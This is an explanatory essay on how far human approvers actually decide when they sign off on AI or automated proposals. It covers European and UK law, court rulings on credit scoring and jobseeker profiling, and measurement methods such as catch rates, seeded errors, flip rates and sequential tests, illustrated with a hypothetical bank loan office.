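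The Wiesbaden court also ordered the data-protection authority to make SCHUFA tell the woman which of her data affected her score most and how changes in them would have altered it, though SCHUFA may keep its formulas secret. The order follows a February 2025 Court of Justice ruling about an Austrian woman whose mobile phone company turned her down after an automated credit check. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) describes the standard as "meaningful information about the logic involved". An applicant who receives this information can dispute a specific detail, such as an old address that lowered her score.

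Regulators have also acted where nobody reviewed the decision. An Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the agency KSV1870. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site, the Austrian authority banned the agency from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. But the authority accepted that the supplier could screen applicants automatically as a necessary step towards a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for failing to explain the process. Article 22 therefore allows organisations to delegate decisions to automated systems in some cases, as long as they are open about it.

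### An Austrian test of human involvement

SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies, but the credit officer's bank computes its own scores. Austria's public employment service does too, so the dispute over its system, AMAS, is closer to her situation. AMAS sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and those with low chances lost access to expensive specialist training. The data-protection authority banned AMAS in 2020. In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the system didn't breach Article 22.

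The court's reasons, as PPC Land reports them, describe real human involvement fairly concretely. An adviser always interviewed the jobseeker first. Advisers could see why the system had assigned a category, and had to change it if their own assessment differed. The system could not overwrite their corrections. The service tracked how often advisers changed the system's results, so that it could step in if an adviser accepted them routinely. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints. Advisers were also supposed to consider motivation, debts and housing problems, which the system left out.

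Polish clerks also interviewed people and could change the result, but they almost never changed it. The Austrian authority had warned of this danger, citing experts who found that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation. The court replied that there was no sign of advisers doing so, given their instructions and the controls. But the ban had effectively shut the system down from 2021, so the court was largely judging rules and plans. Of the safeguards it listed, only the tracking of routine acceptance could show whether the others work.

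### What regulators call meaningful

Most rules on human oversight are less detailed than the Austrian court's ruling. Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

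None of the seven defined the term precisely, but Green finds three expectations in them. The approver must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system. European data-protection guidance rules out a "token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says a decision is still automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it.

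Some of this guidance also warns that regulators should treat a system's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often. The agreement rate is a poor test on its own, because a careful officer with an excellent scoring system would fail it. A regulator would learn more by measuring how approvers respond to wrong proposals.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes the standard into law. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful involvement. The act also permits more automated decisions than before, provided that people can find out about them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This wider permission doesn't cover decisions that use sensitive data such as health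 records. Because a British bank can often automate a decision lawfully, it has less reason to employ someone just to sign off on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and for deciding who qualifies for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

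The act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties, but most global companies now have until December 2027, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). McClune complains that nobody explains how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

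### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Green's main objection is that such rules can do harm. If people cannot reliably catch a system's mistakes, a rule requiring their approval gives false comfort and makes it easier for a government to adopt a system it shouldn't use. The rule also moves blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who signs off. Green notes that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as precise and objective, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics questioned it.

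Green gives a starker example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before they start using it.

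Green's argument is strongest where the approver has no means of checking, as at Cigna. It is weaker in Allegheny County, where people did limit the damage from a faulty system, and Green acknowledges the study of that case as an exception. The bail judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, also did better than the tool she could overrule. These cases support his demand for evidence about each system more than his general pessimism about human oversight.

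Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a named person gives those affected someone to challenge, even if she catches few errors. A rejected applicant can ask her for reasons, send her missing documents and appeal her decision. The unemployed people whom Poland profiled had no such recourse, which Panoptykon considered a serious fault.

Van Terheyden's appeal supports only part of this reply. Knowing the names of the doctor who had refused his claim and of the second doctor didn't help him. He won because his plan let him take the case to an outsider who read his record. Few patients go that far, and Green criticizes Article 22 for the same reason, since it leaves people to seek a human review after the decision has already harmed them.

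An officer's signature can weaken an applicant's right to challenge a decision. Under Article 22, the rights to human intervention and to contest the result apply when a decision is solely automated. If a court accepts a hurried signature as real human involvement, the applicant loses those rights. The SCHUFA ruling prevents this when the decision depends almost entirely on a score from another company. When a bank scores its own customers, the applicant still has to persuade a court that the officer's approval made no difference, and the bank holds the evidence for that.

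## Measuring who decides

Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 loan proposals, 30 of them wrong. One credit officer refuses exactly those 30. A colleague refuses 30 at random, which catches about one wrong proposal and turns away about 29 good customers. Both officers approve 97% of the proposals, the same rate at which Claude Code users approve permission prompts.

An approval rate shows how often people refuse an AI's proposals, but not whether they refuse the right ones. Researchers use a similar measure, the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. It has the same problem, since it doesn't show whether people were right to agree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI, and eight of them reported an agreement fraction.

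### Catch rates and false refusals

Two other rates tell the officers apart:

catch rate = wrong proposals refused or corrected ÷ all wrong proposals

false-refusal rate = good proposals refused ÷ all good proposals

The first officer refuses 100% of bad proposals and 0% of good ones. Her colleague refuses about 3% of each, so his refusals are unrelated to the quality of the proposals. A bank needs both figures, because an officer who refused every proposal would also catch every bad one.

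To calculate them, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of both approved and refused files. An audit of refusals alone shows how many were justified, but not how many errors were approved.

The two rates also help to explain why an officer misses errors. She may be unable to tell good proposals from bad, or she may suspect the bad ones but want more evidence before she refuses. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists took from research on radar, separates these. If H is the catch rate and F the false-refusal rate, then

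sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2.05. A higher d′ means the officer is better at telling wrong proposals from good ones. A higher c means the officer wants stronger evidence before refusing.

| Officer | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
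|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 30% | 0.23% | 2.31 | 1.68 |
| Carla | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |

Ben and Carla catch the same share of errors. Ben is as good as Ana at seeing which proposals are wrong but more reluctant to refuse them, so the bank might help him by making refusals easier. Carla finds it harder to see which proposals are wrong, and probably needs more time, training or evidence.

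*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed analysing human oversight in this way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows what the method can add. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of which were misleading. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and some had no AI at all.

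Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people without AI did, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not prevent the shift. The recommendations changed which mistakes people tended to make, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown. A similar shift could lead a bank to turn away fewer good customers and make more bad loans.

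The method works only when the right answer is known, and its simple formulas assume that good and bad proposals produce equally varied impressions. The formulas also break down at rates of 0% and 100%, so a perfect officer would have infinite sensitivity. Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit, so a low threshold there means readiness to accept, while in the table it means readiness to refuse.

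### Planting errors

Real errors may be too rare to measure how well an individual officer catches them. At a 2% error rate, an officer who handles 500 files sees about ten wrong ones. If she catches six, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 31% and 83%.

A bank can collect evidence faster by planting errors in the proposals, as long as it stops them before any money moves. It knows which errors it planted, so it doesn't need an audit to find them. Anthropic's test of 1,053 professional testers used this method, with one planted command per session.

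Airports have long used a similar technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software shows a message that the threat was artificial and records whether she caught it.

These records let an airport see whether detection gets worse as a shift goes on, as research on vigilance suggests it should. The share of bags that screeners flag can't show this, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged bags hold a threat. A bank could similarly compare its officers' catch rates by workload and time of day.

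Seeded errors also give a rough estimate of how many real errors officers miss. If officers catch 60% of the seeded errors and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which they missed eight. The estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. An extra zero in a loan proposal is easy to spot, so a high catch rate for such errors is weak evidence that officers would catch forged invoices.

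Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. If a bank raises the error rate from 2% to 5%, its officers may catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work. A planted error also tests only the steps that come after the bank inserts it. A false figure in a summary can show whether the officer checks the summary, but not whether she would notice that the system had wrongly turned away other applicants.

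The test also needs proposals known to be good, since officers who expect planted errors might start refusing too many. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for tests for every high-risk use of AI, in which overseers would have to show that they can use good advice and can ignore or correct bad advice.

### How far people move from their first answer

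Many proposals are amounts, and an officer may go part of the way towards one without accepting it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the officer writes down £40,000 for the café before she sees the system's proposal of £25,000, then settles on £30,000. She has moved £10,000 of the £15,000 between her first figure and the system's, so the weight is 0.67. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this approach to research on human advisers, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it.

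A high weight can be sensible. If the officer's and the system's errors are unrelated and neither leans high or low, the most accurate blend gives the system a weight of

(officer's typical error)² ÷ [(officer's typical error)² + (system's typical error)²]

If the officer is typically off by £10,000 and the system by £5,000, the best weight for the system's estimate is 0.8, so her 0.67 would be slightly too low. When both estimates are based on the same summary, their errors are probably related and this formula no longer applies.

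The measure requires the officer's answer from before she saw the advice, so it can't detect any influence the system already had through the summary. It is also unstable when her first answer is close to the advice. If she begins at £26,000, sees £25,000 and ends at £28,000, her weight is −2. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may come from officers who all settle halfway between their own figure and the system's, or from some who always adopt its figure and others who never do.

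For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is how often people switch to the proposal after disagreeing with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that only disagreements count because, if the officer and the system agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, which leaves four outcomes.

| First answer | Proposal | Officer switches | Officer keeps her answer |
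|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Helpful switch | Missed correction |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful switch | Correct resistance |

The helpful-switch rate is the share of first-row cases in which she switches, and the harmful-switch rate is the same share for the second row. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. It would include an officer who had made the same mistake before seeing the proposal, even though the advice didn't change her answer.

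Berger and colleagues calculated how often people switched to an AI's answer, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI switched only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they seemed to have some sense of when to switch, but not much.

People also lost accuracy by not switching to the AI's answer more often. The AI disagreed with them and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. By switching when they did, people corrected about 7% of all decisions and spoiled about 2.6%, a net gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points. Switching every time would have gained 8 points. Accepting every proposal would therefore have made people more accurate on these tasks than using their own judgement did, but they would have caught none of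 the AI's mistakes.

The main weakness of switching rates is that they describe review in which people answer before seeing the advice, whereas most offices show the proposal first. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first, and 20 used people without relevant expertise. People who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it, so these experiments could understate how much a proposal influences an officer who hasn't yet formed a view.

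### The flip rate

All of these measures except the weight of advice need a right answer, and even that weight is hard to judge without one. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the standard approach to over-reliance also assumes a right answer exists. Many important decisions have no right answer and, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them.

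The flip rate avoids the problem by changing the proposal at random and watching whether the decision changes too:

flip rate = P(approver chooses A, given that the proposer favours A) − P(approver chooses A, given that the proposer favours B)

The rate is 0 if approvers choose A equally often in both cases, and 100 percentage points if they always choose whatever the proposer favours.

When a fair coin assigns the options, the flip rate is twice the average agreement rate minus 100%, so 86% agreement in the coin-flip trial meant a flip rate of 72 points. This holds whether or not the analysts agreed equally often with both leanings. If they did, the flip rate is 86 − 14. If agreement was 95% for A and 77% for B, it is 95 − (100 − 77), which is also 72.

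The gap between 86 and 72 is agreement by luck. If nobody deliberately goes against the agent's suggestion, a flip rate of 72 points means that 72% of the choices followed the agent and 28% would have been the same either way. Half of that 28% happened to match the coin, which adds 14 points of agreement.

Without the coin, agreement can be very misleading. Suppose a system proposes the smaller of two loans for 90% of applicants, and an officer always chooses the smaller loan because she dislikes risk. They agree 90% of the time, but her flip rate is 0 because the proposal never affects her choice.

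A bank shouldn't set real customers' loan amounts at random, but it can mix closed files into the officers' current work, choosing ones where policy allowed either of two loans. It needs many files, because even with 100 in each group and choices divided about evenly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If the bank can't vary the recommendation, it can withhold it from some files, as the researchers in Dane County did with the judge's risk scores. That comparison shows whether seeing a recommendation changes decisions, but it may miss influence that pushes similar cases in opposite directions.

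People may follow the proposer because it gives good arguments, so a high flip rate doesn't prove that they stopped thinking. To investigate, the bank could remove the reasons from some proposals and leave only the recommended amount. If officers followed the bare amount just as often, the arguments probably didn't influence them. The bank could also show some officers the best case for each loan. If the flip rate then fell sharply, the officers had been responding to a one-sided presentation. Neither test would show which loan was better, because the flip rate measures only the proposer's influence.

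### Time, clicks, edits and reasons

These tests take effort, so organisations are tempted to rely instead on what their software already records. Such records are more useful for ruling out a proper review than for proving that one took place.

Review time is informative when it is too short for anyone to have read the file. Cigna's doctors, for example, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each medical file they denied. Longer times are much weaker evidence. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, and people who received a plain recommendation took 28.9, but their accuracy didn't clearly differ. An officer may also spend ten minutes on a file because she is studying it or because a phone call interrupted her.

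A log of opened documents has a similar limit. If the officer never opened the bank statements, she can't have compared them with the summary unless she saw them elsewhere. But opening them doesn't mean she read them, and once the bank starts counting clicks, she has a reason to open documents she doesn't intend to read.

A bank that counts officers' edits to AI proposals should count changes to the decision, such as raising the amount for a café owner from £25,000 to £30,000, separately from changes to the wording, such as correcting a comma. An officer may leave a proposal unedited because it was already right. Even if she changes the amount substantially, she may have anchored on the proposed figure, so the edit doesn't show what she would have decided alone.

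Written reasons may not show who decided, because the proposer can supply them, as the agent often did in the coin-flip trial. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) suggests a test for such records. Each important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, and a second reader should be able to use the record to predict what happens when the case changes.

"The loan is appropriate for this applicant's risk profile" fails this test because it supports no prediction. If the officer instead writes "I limited the loan to £25,000 because the café's income covers repayments of only £500 a month", a colleague would expect her to approve a larger loan if the café earned twice as much. The bank can check this by giving her a similar file with double the income. If she still signs for £25,000 because the system proposed it, her stated reason didn't decide the case.

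Lumbroso developed the test mainly for AI agents' records of their own choices, but it also suits human approvers. He supports the wider approach with examples from his own work rather than controlled evidence. He acknowledges that a stated condition can be invented, but an invented condition can still be checked, unlike a missing one. He also accepts that a one-word approval may follow real thought, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

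Asking officers whether a decision felt like their own reveals little about influence. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the experiment with secretly steering advisers, 86.5% of people with personal problems called one of the steering advisers helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral one. Raees and Papangelis likewise found that ratings of trust and confidence don't show whether people relied on an AI appropriately. Self-reports are more useful for finding obstacles, since an officer is the best source on whether she has time to open the accounts or fears her supervisor's reaction when she refuses.

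### One loan office, several answers

Suppose a loan office applies these measures for a month. Its officers approve 960 of 1,000 proposals and refuse 40. Auditors recheck every refusal and find that 30 were justified. They also recheck a random quarter of the approvals, 240 files, and find five wrong, which suggests about 20 wrong approvals in total. The officers therefore caught 30 of about 50 wrong proposals. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five mistakes found in the sample.

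The office also runs three tests on closed files. The first uses 200 files for which either a £25,000 or a £40,000 loan would be acceptable, and a coin toss determines which amount the system recommends. In the second, officers write down an amount for each of 50 files before seeing the proposal. In the third, officers answer yes or no on 100 difficult files whose outcomes the bank knows, then see the system's answer and may change their own.

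| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
| Catch rate | 30 of about 50 | about 60% |
| False-refusal rate | 10 of about 950 | about 1% |
| Flip rate | 90% − 20% | 70 points |
| Weight of advice | Average over 50 files | 0.3 |
| Helpful-switch rate | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Harmful-switch rate | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The catch rate and the flip rate cover different files, so each alone supports a different conclusion about who decides. The officers were a real safeguard against clear errors, most of which they stopped, but the system largely decided the close calls. On those, officers chose the smaller loan 90% of the time when the system favoured it and 20% when it didn't. If a fifth of the month's 1,000 files were that close, the system's preference decided about 140 of them, far more than the 30 errors the officers caught.

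The weight of advice seems to contradict the flip rate, even though both tests concern loan amounts. Officers moved only 30% of the way towards the system's figure in the first test, but followed its choice of loan most of the time in the second. This may be because they had to commit to an amount first in the weight-of-advice test, but saw the proposal at once in the flip test, as they do in their daily work. If so, the flip rate is the better guide to who currently decides the amounts. The low weight of advice suggests that officers might decide differently if the bank asked for their view first, but the heart-sound experiment is a reason to test this before relying on it.

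On the difficult files, the officers and the system disagreed 30 times. The system was right in 20 of these cases and the officers in 10. The officers switched to the system's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their switches showed no ability to tell when the system was right.

The bank might respond to the five harmful switches by telling its officers to trust the system less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this could make matters worse. It splits the loss in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

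Suppose the files contain enough information for an ideal officer to tell who is right every time. She would switch only in the 20 cases where the system was right and get all 30 disagreements correct. The real officers switched 15 times and got 15 cases correct, ten by switching to the right answer and five by keeping it. An ideal officer limited to 15 switches would use them all on cases where the system was right and keep her own answer in the ten cases where she was right, getting 25 correct.

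reliance loss = 30 − 25 = 5 decisions

discrimination loss = 25 − 15 = 10 decisions

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most an ideal officer could gain over the officer or the system alone, whichever does better. Here, always following the system would get 20 decisions right, and an ideal officer could gain ten more. The officers got fewer than 20 right. Relying on the system too little caused one loss, and following it at the wrong times caused a loss twice as large. Telling them to switch to the system's answer less often would increase the first loss and would not reduce the second.

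Real data can show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from the experiment on explanations by Bansal and Wu's team. People followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Better explanations would therefore help people recognise which answers to doubt, rather than change how much they trust the AI overall.

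The ideal officer is the hardest part of the framework to estimate. When every file is different, a statistical model can match each file to its known outcome, which can make perfect judgement look possible when it isn't. The bank should therefore treat the discrimination loss as an upper limit on what better review could recover.

### Affecting, improving and understanding a decision

An approver can affect decisions without improving them, as the officer who refused at random did. To find out whether approvers improve decisions, an organisation should compare the final results with what the proposer would have achieved alone. In the invented office, review stopped 30 bad loans and turned away ten good customers. That is an improvement if the bank saves more on the 30 than it loses on the ten and on the officers' time.

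Sometimes a person can hardly improve on the AI's answers. In one study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Berger and colleagues put the AI's accuracy on that task at 87% and people's unaided accuracy at 51%, barely better than guessing. An ideal combination of the two would have done only slightly better than the AI alone. An approver in that position could be much more accurate with the AI's help than without it and still add nothing to its answers.

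An approver can also improve decisions without understanding them. If the system tends to overestimate the income of seasonal businesses, an officer who refuses every seaside café will catch many errors, even if she doesn't know why they occur. Her catch rate will fall sharply when a software update fixes that fault and introduces another. Lumbroso's test can reveal this weakness, because the officer's record won't predict what she does with a seaside café with steady winter income.

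But understanding has no effect if the approver can't act on it. An officer who spots a mistake after the bank has paid out the loan may have no influence on the decision, however well they understand the file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework by Sterz and colleagues that lists four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue can undermine), and the intention to do the job properly. A low catch rate shows that at least one of these is missing, but not which.

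In workshops, the same researchers gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises, each with 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. An employer who recorded only the errors they missed might have blamed their competence or motivation, when the task had given them too little time.

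## Watching for drift in a working organisation

In the loan office's month of tests, its officers caught about 60% of wrong proposals and overrode about 4% of all proposals. If they override only 2% a year later, the system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. The office can tell which only if it has kept measuring in the same way.

### Setting up the routine

The office starts by listing every type of decision that the system proposes and a person approves. For each type, it notes the yearly volume, the harm a wrong decision does and whether anyone can undo it. The list should include recommendations to turn people away. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that hiring managers often gave high-scoring candidates proper attention but rejected low-scoring ones after a glance. An employer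 that checked only its shortlists would have missed those quick rejections.

For each decision, the software should then store what the approver saw. In a World Economic Forum article, Bader asks companies to record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, and who approved the result. In the café owner's case, that means keeping the rejected £40,000 option, the half-page summary, the prefilled £25,000 and the version of the system that produced them. The office also needs to keep the officer's decision and any later reversal by a supervisor.

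The best time to set a baseline is before the system is introduced, while officers still decide unaided. An office that did not do this can test its officers on closed files with the recommendations removed. The baseline should cover busy and quiet months, or an ordinary seasonal dip will look like drift.

After that, the office samples decisions at random on a fixed schedule. It also decides in advance who must act on a bad result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of an AI that evaluates job applicants. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. Someone who watches the whole system can warn colleagues and stop the evaluations, and compliance staff can also stop them and suggest repairs. The bank might require its head of credit risk to cut officers' caseloads within a week if the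 catch rate falls below 45%. The head's bonus shouldn't depend on the number of loans processed.

The bank chose the 45% itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define a clear standard for effective oversight. Sampling also can't replace review where the law requires it. According to *Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, draft UK guidance says that occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked.

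### Seeded errors

Planting wrong proposals usually takes less work than any other way of tracking the catch rate. If each review takes ten minutes, officers spend about 16 hours reviewing 97 planted errors, and someone also has to invent the errors.

To protect customers, the bank can invent applicants instead of altering real people's files, and have the payment system block every planted file. Someone outside the loan team should keep the list of planted files. Officers should know that the bank plants errors, but not when.

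By 1964, people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to help radar monitors and factory inspectors, according to a remark quoted in Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*. Airports now do this on a very large scale. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted threats also caught more of the real weapons and dummy bombs that testers carried through. But they caught 79% of the testers' items, a lower share than of the planted threats, so the scores overstated how well the airport was protected.

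At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, quality staff test analysts by preparing entire cases with known answers and submitting them as ordinary work. Case managers stand between the analysts and the people who request forensic work, an arrangement that *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes as essential for blind testing. By November 2016 the programme covered five sections (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 such cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

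These screeners and analysts do their own searching, so the programmes don't show how well seeding works when people approve an AI's proposals. In that setting, seeding is still mostly a recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes regular planted anomalies in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), provided that they harm neither the public nor the operators' performance. The checklist is a self-assessment aid with no legal pass mark. The ICO's *Human review* lists as an option "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance contained a similar idea, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025).

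### Blind second decisions

Seeded errors reveal little about close calls, where neither answer is wrong. A second officer can check these by deciding the same file from the original records, without seeing the system's recommendation or the first officer's answer. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced a version of this for firearms evidence, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's findings.

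Suppose the first officers agree with the system on 96 of 100 sampled files, and the second officers agree with it on 84. If the two groups are equally able and use the same records, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 12 percentage points. If the gap was 5 points in the baseline year, the increase suggests that the system has gained influence, though the gap can also widen because the second officers are out of practice. The gap doesn't show who was right, so a third person should recheck the disagreements.

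This design takes more labour than seeding. If an unaided decision takes 40 minutes, 100 of them take about 67 hours. The customer may wait longer, and another employee reads her private records. If the second decision comes after the loan is made, it may reveal a mistake that has already done harm. The bank should therefore make second decisions before the first ones take effect where it can, limit access to the files, and have a rule for correcting mistakes.

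American laboratories that read cervical smears follow a related rule. They must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that staff have read as negative, including some from high-risk patients, and the first reader shouldn't know which slides the laboratory will choose. The check is only partly blind, because the second reader can infer that the first found nothing, but it covers the group of cases that would contain any missed disease. The equivalent for a bank is to recheck approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the person agreed with the AI.

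### Withheld and delayed recommendations

The office can also hide the recommendation from the approver in a random subset of files. If officers choose the smaller loan in 70% of files when they see the system recommend it, and in 50% of similar files when the recommendation is hidden, then seeing it raises the rate by about 20 percentage points. Repeating the comparison each year shows whether the system's influence is growing. The Dane County researchers withheld risk scores in this way, and so did the EU's Joint Research Centre in experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that participants in those experiments were no more inclined to follow a fair system than an unfair one.

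Withholding good advice can hurt people. If officers alone get 10% of decisions wrong, and officers with the system get 4% wrong, withholding the recommendation from 100 files produces about six extra mistakes. It is safer to delay the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own answer, as in decide-first review. This adds time to each file, but no customer loses the benefit of the advice altogether.

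A bank should therefore delay the AI's recommendations on live files and withhold them completely only on closed ones. It should leave out urgent cases, choose files at random so that no group of customers is affected more than others, and stop the test if mistakes rise. This design is still only a proposal as a permanent routine for offices. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual framework for software security, suggests tracking how often reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's, and how often the two disagree.

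### How many cases it takes

Small samples can easily hide a large decline. Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, each period needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

seeded errors. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 60% to 40%, this gives (1.386 + 0.582)² ÷ 0.04, or about 97. If one decision in 50 is a seeded error, the office needs 4,850 decisions in the baseline period and the same number in the later one.

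| Fall in catch rate | Seeded errors per period | Decisions, at one seed in 50 | Time at 1,000 decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 20% | 23 | 1,150 | 5 weeks |
| 60% to 40% | 97 | 4,850 | 5 months |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 19,400 | 19 months |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many seeds. An office of this size can notice a collapse within weeks, but a slow decline could continue for more than a year before the office had enough data to confirm it. The formula also allows for changes in either direction, which is sensible because influence can fade, as it did among Kentucky's judges.

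### What a small team can do

A team that handles 200 proposals a month and plants an error in one of every 50 would need about two years to see 97 planted errors. Planting one in every 20 would shorten the wait to about ten months, but officers may become more alert when errors are so common.

A running count is faster. The team starts at zero, adds one whenever an officer misses a seeded error and subtracts one whenever an officer catches one. If the count reaches 7, the team treats its review as weakened. If it reaches −4, the team records a pass and starts again from zero. This is a simple form of the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. If the true catch rate is still 60%, about 5% of rounds end in a false alarm. If it has fallen to 40%, about 81% of rounds end in an alarm, and a round takes 25 seeded errors on average.

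The method is quick because it treats the 60% baseline as known and tests only for a fall. It is less likely to detect small falls. If the catch rate has slipped to 50%, it raises an alarm in only 36% of rounds. Each round also brings another chance of a false alarm, so an alarm should lead to a closer look before anyone changes the process.

The team could instead set aside a day for testing. If five officers each review 20 wrong proposals mixed with 20 good ones, the team gets 100 results on wrong proposals that day. Because the officers know it is a test, the results show how well they can review, which may be better than they usually do.

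An organisation's ordinary override log can show that review has collapsed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, but a short run without overrides can happen by chance. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and an officer catches 60% of its errors, she should override at least 1.2% of proposals on average. At that rate, she would have about a 30% chance of overriding none of 100 proposals, but only about a 0.2% chance of overriding none of 500.

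### Has the system improved, or has review weakened?

The officers' fall in overrides from about 4% to 2% could have happened in two very different ways.

| In 1,000 proposals | Baseline | Better system | Weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Good proposals overridden | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total overrides | 40 | 22 | 22 |
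| Wrong proposals approved | 20 | 8 | 38 |

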